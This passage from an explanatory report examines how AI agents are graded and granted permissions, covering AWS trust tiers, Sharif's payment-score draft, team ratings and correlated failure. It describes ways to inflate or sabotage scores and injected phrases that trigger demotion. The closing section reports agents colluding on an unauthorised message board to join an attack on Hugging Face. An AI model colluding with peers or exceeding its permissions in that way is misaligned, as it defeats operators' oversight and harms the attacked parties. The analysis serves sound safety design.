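Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within its permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and this is known to be impossible. The proof rules out a perfect predictor, but a payment tool can still reject anything above $500 because it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

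### Permissions that widen and narrow

Graduated permissions start an agent with little authority, add more as its record grows, and take some away after failures. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a version for customers of Amazon's cloud business:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
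| T3, Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, while humans review anomalies |
| T4, Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up a tier, it must keep its score above the promotion threshold for a whole window of 50 actions. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, while demotion happens at the bottom itself. An agent therefore enters T4 at 96 and leaves it at 91, which stops it from switching back and forth when its score hovers near a boundary. A low safety score or a detected attack on the agent's instructions causes immediate demotion, even if its total score is high.

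Software outside the agent enforces the tier by hiding forbidden tools from the agent and blocking any call to them. When human operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, the safety score cannot exceed 70. AWS also inserts test cases with known answers into a small share of live traffic.

The 50-action window is the weak point, because a clean run of that length is compatible with a failure rate as high as 5.8%. That is far too high for an agent with full access whose actions are checked only afterwards. An agent that handled 200 requests a day would fill the window in six hours. AWS offers the numbers as a starting template and reports no results from using them. A customer whose agent moves money should require thousands of actions before granting it T4.

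Sharif instead requires an agent to spend 7 days at L1, 14 at L2 and 30 at L3, a total of 51 days, before it can reach L4. These waiting periods matter because his score is easy to raise. It has five equally weighted components: verified code, successful payments, consistent behaviour, time in service and freedom from anomalies. Each successful payment also adds half a point, up to a bonus of 30. The draft sets no minimum payment size, so sixty payments of one cent would earn the whole bonus. An agent with unverified code and no credit for time in service could get 60 points from the other three components and 30 from the bonus, which is enough for the $50,000 limit.

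The bonus also protects an established agent from losing its level. A perfect agent with the full bonus has 130 points before the score is capped at 100. Three anomalies at once reduce the bonus by 20 points. Even if the anomaly component then fell to zero, the agent would have 90 points and stay at L4, as long as its other components did not fall. Applying the cap before the penalties would fix this.

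Sharif has since proposed a wider version of the idea. Sharif (2026), in *ATTP*, extends limits from payments to agents' actions in general.

A permission can also expire automatically. In sample code from Attestix's *Reputation Scoring Guide*, an agent that scores at least 0.7 receives a permission that lasts four hours, and an agent that scores lower receives none. The time limit reduces the damage if the score later falls. The single cut-off is cruder than AWS's tiers, since an agent at 0.69 can't do even low-risk work.

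### When a grade should lapse

Every grade needs an expiry date, because a recent time stamp of the kind Hood requires doesn't mean the evidence is recent. If a claim covers 90 days, the grade should change to NR on day 91 unless new evidence supports it.

Sharif instead deducts 10 points after 30 days without activity, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. He expects the 30-point penalty to drop an agent to about L0, but by his formula the perfect agent with 130 points would still score 100. The penalty also disappears as soon as the agent becomes active again, so an agent idle for a year could return with its old limit even if its operator had changed everything about it in the meantime.

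Changes to the agent should end or narrow the grade before the expiry date. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

| Event | What the issuer should do |
|---|---|
| New base model | Suspend the grade, repeat the staged tests and start a new record |
| New tool | Repeat the tests, and leave tasks that use the tool unrated until there is evidence |
| Refund limit rises from $500 to $2,000 | Keep the grade for refunds up to $500 and leave larger ones unrated |
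| Small edit to the instructions | Repeat the tests and mark the grade as provisional |
| Serious failure | Suspend the grade at once and publish a finding by a fixed date |

People disagree about how much of its record an agent should keep when its operator changes the model. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8259*, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents' identity and reputation, one participant suggested that it might be simplest to make each new model start from scratch. Another agreed that inherited reputation becomes dangerous when an upgrade can change the agent completely. But if every new model started from scratch, operators would lose their grade even when they installed a safer model, and some would keep an old one to protect their grade. Showing the agent's longer history beside the new grade reduces the incentive to keep the old model.

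AWS runs tests automatically whenever a developer changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools. The tests include attacks, and one unauthorised tool call blocks the release. But if a model provider updates the model without renaming it, the developer's files don't change and the tests may not run, so an issuer should also repeat them on a schedule.

After an incident, buyers need to know quickly, but the issuer needs time to investigate. Marking the agent "Suspended, under review" meets both needs better than immediately rating it D, because with a D the issuer would be blaming the operator before anyone had read the logs. Sharif requires a revoked agent to fail every trust query within one second, and wants a freeze that can cover one agent, all of one developer's agents, or every agent. Freezing every agent would stop a widespread attack, but the same power would let one mistaken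 or compromised organisation halt every payment that depends on it.

When an agent's score falls, platforms that rely on a copy of the old score also need to find out. Remno's *Trust Scoring* describes a planned certificate that an agent could show to other platforms as proof of its score. The certificate's signature would still be valid after the score fell, so a platform that checked only the signature would accept an outdated score. Each platform would also have to check whether Remno had revoked the certificate.

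The issuer should publish each agent's full grade history, with the date, the agent's version and the reason for each change. Sharif's public query returns the current score, the number of payments, the success rate and the days in operation, but no past scores. A buyer who sees a score of 65 can't tell whether it rose from 40 or fell from 90.

### How quickly a grade should react

Lowering a grade after every failure will downgrade many good agents, while waiting for a pattern will delay the downgrade of agents that have become worse. An agent that handles 200 refund requests a day and fails once in 10,000, exactly the rate the refund claim allows, will fail once every 50 days on average. If it becomes ten times worse and fails once in 1,000, it will fail once every five days on average.

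| Rule for a downgrade | Chance that the good agent is downgraded within 30 days | Average time to catch the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 45% | 5 days |
| Three failures within 30 days | 2% | About 15 days |

Under the slower rule, the shop pays about two more bad refunds. A stable grade is worth that if each refund costs $900, but not if each costs $50,000. The issuer can use the slower rule for small failures and suspend the grade after a single large one.

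Rules that demote an agent quickly also give outsiders a way to lower its grade. AWS demotes an agent as soon as it detects injected instructions, and one of its filters only checks the agent's tool calls for known phrases. If a customer put such a phrase in a complaint and the agent copied the complaint into a support ticket, the filter might trigger a demotion even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

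Sharif's draft has a more serious version of this problem. When someone tries to pass an identity check as a given agent and fails, that agent loses points, with a recommended penalty of 10. An impostor without the agent's key would fail every time, and each failure would lower the real agent's score. Six failures could turn a bonus of +30 into −30. An agent with 80 points from its components would then fall to 50, which would cut its limit from $50,000 to $100. Sharif writes that outsiders can't trigger anomalies without the agent's credentials, but under his rule each failed check also adds to the agent's anomaly count. The service should count these attempts against whoever made them.

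### When many buyers act on one downgrade

If a thousand shops block every agent rated below A, a downgrade to BBB will cut an agent off from all of them within minutes. Unprocessed refunds will pile up, and the shops may all move to the same replacement, which then has to handle more work than it ever has. If a judge model's false alarm caused the downgrade, the disruption would have been unnecessary.

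The same thing happened in the bond market on a much larger scale. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on a single day in January 2008. Mass downgrades triggered sales of assets that had lost investment grade, and the downgrades helped cause the collapse of the market in subprime securities. They were mostly deserved, but they did more damage because they came late and all at once, and because many investors had tied their decisions to the same ratings.

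Buyers can reduce the disruption from a downgrade by narrowing an agent's permissions instead of blocking it. A shop could respond to a BBB rating by lowering the agent's limit from $500 to $50 and sending anything larger to a manager. Issuers can help by announcing changes to their method in advance, so that buyers don't mistake a stricter formula for worse behavior by the agents. Neither step should delay suspending an agent that is sending money to a fraudster.

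### Rating a team of agents

Many operators run several agents together, and Mnemom sells a rating for such teams. A team has between 2 and 50 agents, and an agent can belong to more than one. Garden gives these weights:

| Component | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence history | 35% | How consistently the members' values have fitted together |
| Member quality | 25% | The members' own ratings, with weak members counting more |
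| Track record | 20% | The share of past assessments that found low risk |
| Stability | 10% | How seldom members join or leave |
| Assessment density | 10% | How many assessments there are, and how recent |

Mnemom recalculates a team's score when a member joins or leaves, and lowers it immediately if the company's software pauses a member. A rule that forbids one member from taking an action applies to the whole team.

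Giving extra weight to weak members is sensible, because one careless agent can undo the others' work. The stability component is harder to defend after an incident. An operator who removes a dangerous agent could lose points for changing the team, which would discourage operators from removing such agents.

Coherence has a less obvious drawback. It can raise the rating of a team of identical agents, even though they are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Five copies of one agent would probably have perfect coherence. With a member quality of 0.90 and full marks on everything else, they would score 975 out of 1,000. Five agents on different models, with a coherence of 0.80 and the same scores otherwise, would get 905, which is 70 points lower.

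Mnemom does try to measure shared risk elsewhere. According to the directory There's An AI For That, the company's team assessments use three methods from finance, including DebtRank, which estimates how one bank's distress spreads to others. The results can affect the rating through the track record, which makes up only a fifth of the score. Neither source shows how well methods built for banks work on agents.

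Some other checks have much lower thresholds. Glama's *team_trust_check* documents a tool that counts any team of two or more as trusted if the team scores at least 10 out of 100. The tool also identifies the weakest members, which is more useful than the overall result.

### Why good grades do not add up

Suppose the shop has a second agent check every refund that the first one wants to pay. Each agent makes a mistake on 1% of tasks, and money is lost only when both are wrong. The risk depends on whether they make their mistakes independently:

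| | Independent mistakes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is wrong | 1.99% | 1% |
| Both are wrong | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

The individual grades are identical in both columns. With a shared cause, the second agent is useless as a check, since it approves exactly the refunds that it should have stopped. (If the agents did separate steps and the shop needed both to be right, sharing a cause would actually help, because mistakes would affect fewer tasks.)

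Even a small overlap in the agents' mistakes makes it much more likely that both are wrong. If a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a shared cause, both are wrong on about 0.108% of tasks, or 1 in 925. That is eleven times the risk with independent agents.

Agents can fail together for a shared reason, such as running on the same model, following the same instructions or reading the same forged document. One agent can also influence another, as when the second reads only a persuasive summary written by the first. AWS gives a chain of delegating agents the lowest tier of any member, which stops a restricted agent from borrowing another's permissions. This rule doesn't measure how often the agents fail together. To measure that for two agents, an issuer has to give both the same difficult cases and count the ones that both get wrong.

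### Highly rated mortgage securities in 2008

Rating agencies made this mistake with mortgages. The top layer of a mortgage security is safe only if borrowers are unlikely to default together.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss on that layer is about 1 in 27,000. But if one year in ten is bad for housing, each loan might have a 20% chance of default in a bad year and 3.3% in other years. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the chance of a loss on the top layer rises to about 9%.

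The agencies and banks expected something closer to the first case. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, successful loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers wherever risky mortgages were concentrated, and the securities proved highly correlated. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had kept some of the layers they considered safest, and suffered some of the greatest losses.

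CDOs made this worse by pooling layers of mortgage securities and dividing them again. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show that dividing a pool into layers amplifies any error in judging the risk of the assets in it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes one manager's eight mortgage CDOs. Two defaulted on interest payments, including those on bonds first rated AAA, and the other six were downgraded to junk.

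Correlation, fees and poor data all inflated the ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), say one of the main causes was models that missed the link between defaults and the wider economy, but they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

A base model that many shops' refund agents share could do for them what the housing market did for mortgages.

### Linked conduct in the Hugging Face incident

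The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives the clearest evidence so far that one agent's conduct can be linked to another's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly.

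If agents instead failed independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining such an attack, 1,200 agents would produce about one attacker.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all had the same kind of task, which many of them could not complete honestly. The agents also directed each other. In a random sample of 30, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined partly because they were inclined to help peers.

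These numbers can't separate the effect of the shared model from that of the messages. They also come only from agents that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so 700 in 1,200 is not the rate at which agents in general would join an attack. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expect some errors remain. The setting, a test of hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, was also very different from a shop's refund desk.

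The incident is still a strong reason not to assume independence. A rating based on how each agent behaves on its own would contain no evidence about what the agent does when hundreds of others ask for its help. An issuer that rates teams should therefore test the members together, including when one has gone wrong and tries to recruit the rest.

Buyers and marketplaces can also limit how much depends on one model. Sharif's combined limit covers all the agents of one developer, but not agents from different developers that run on the same model. If 1,000 developers each had one L3 agent on that model, a trick that worked on all of them could cost $5 million in a day, even though every agent stayed within its own limit. A marketplace could prevent this by adding a daily limit for each base model. It can enforce that limit only if operators disclose which models they use.
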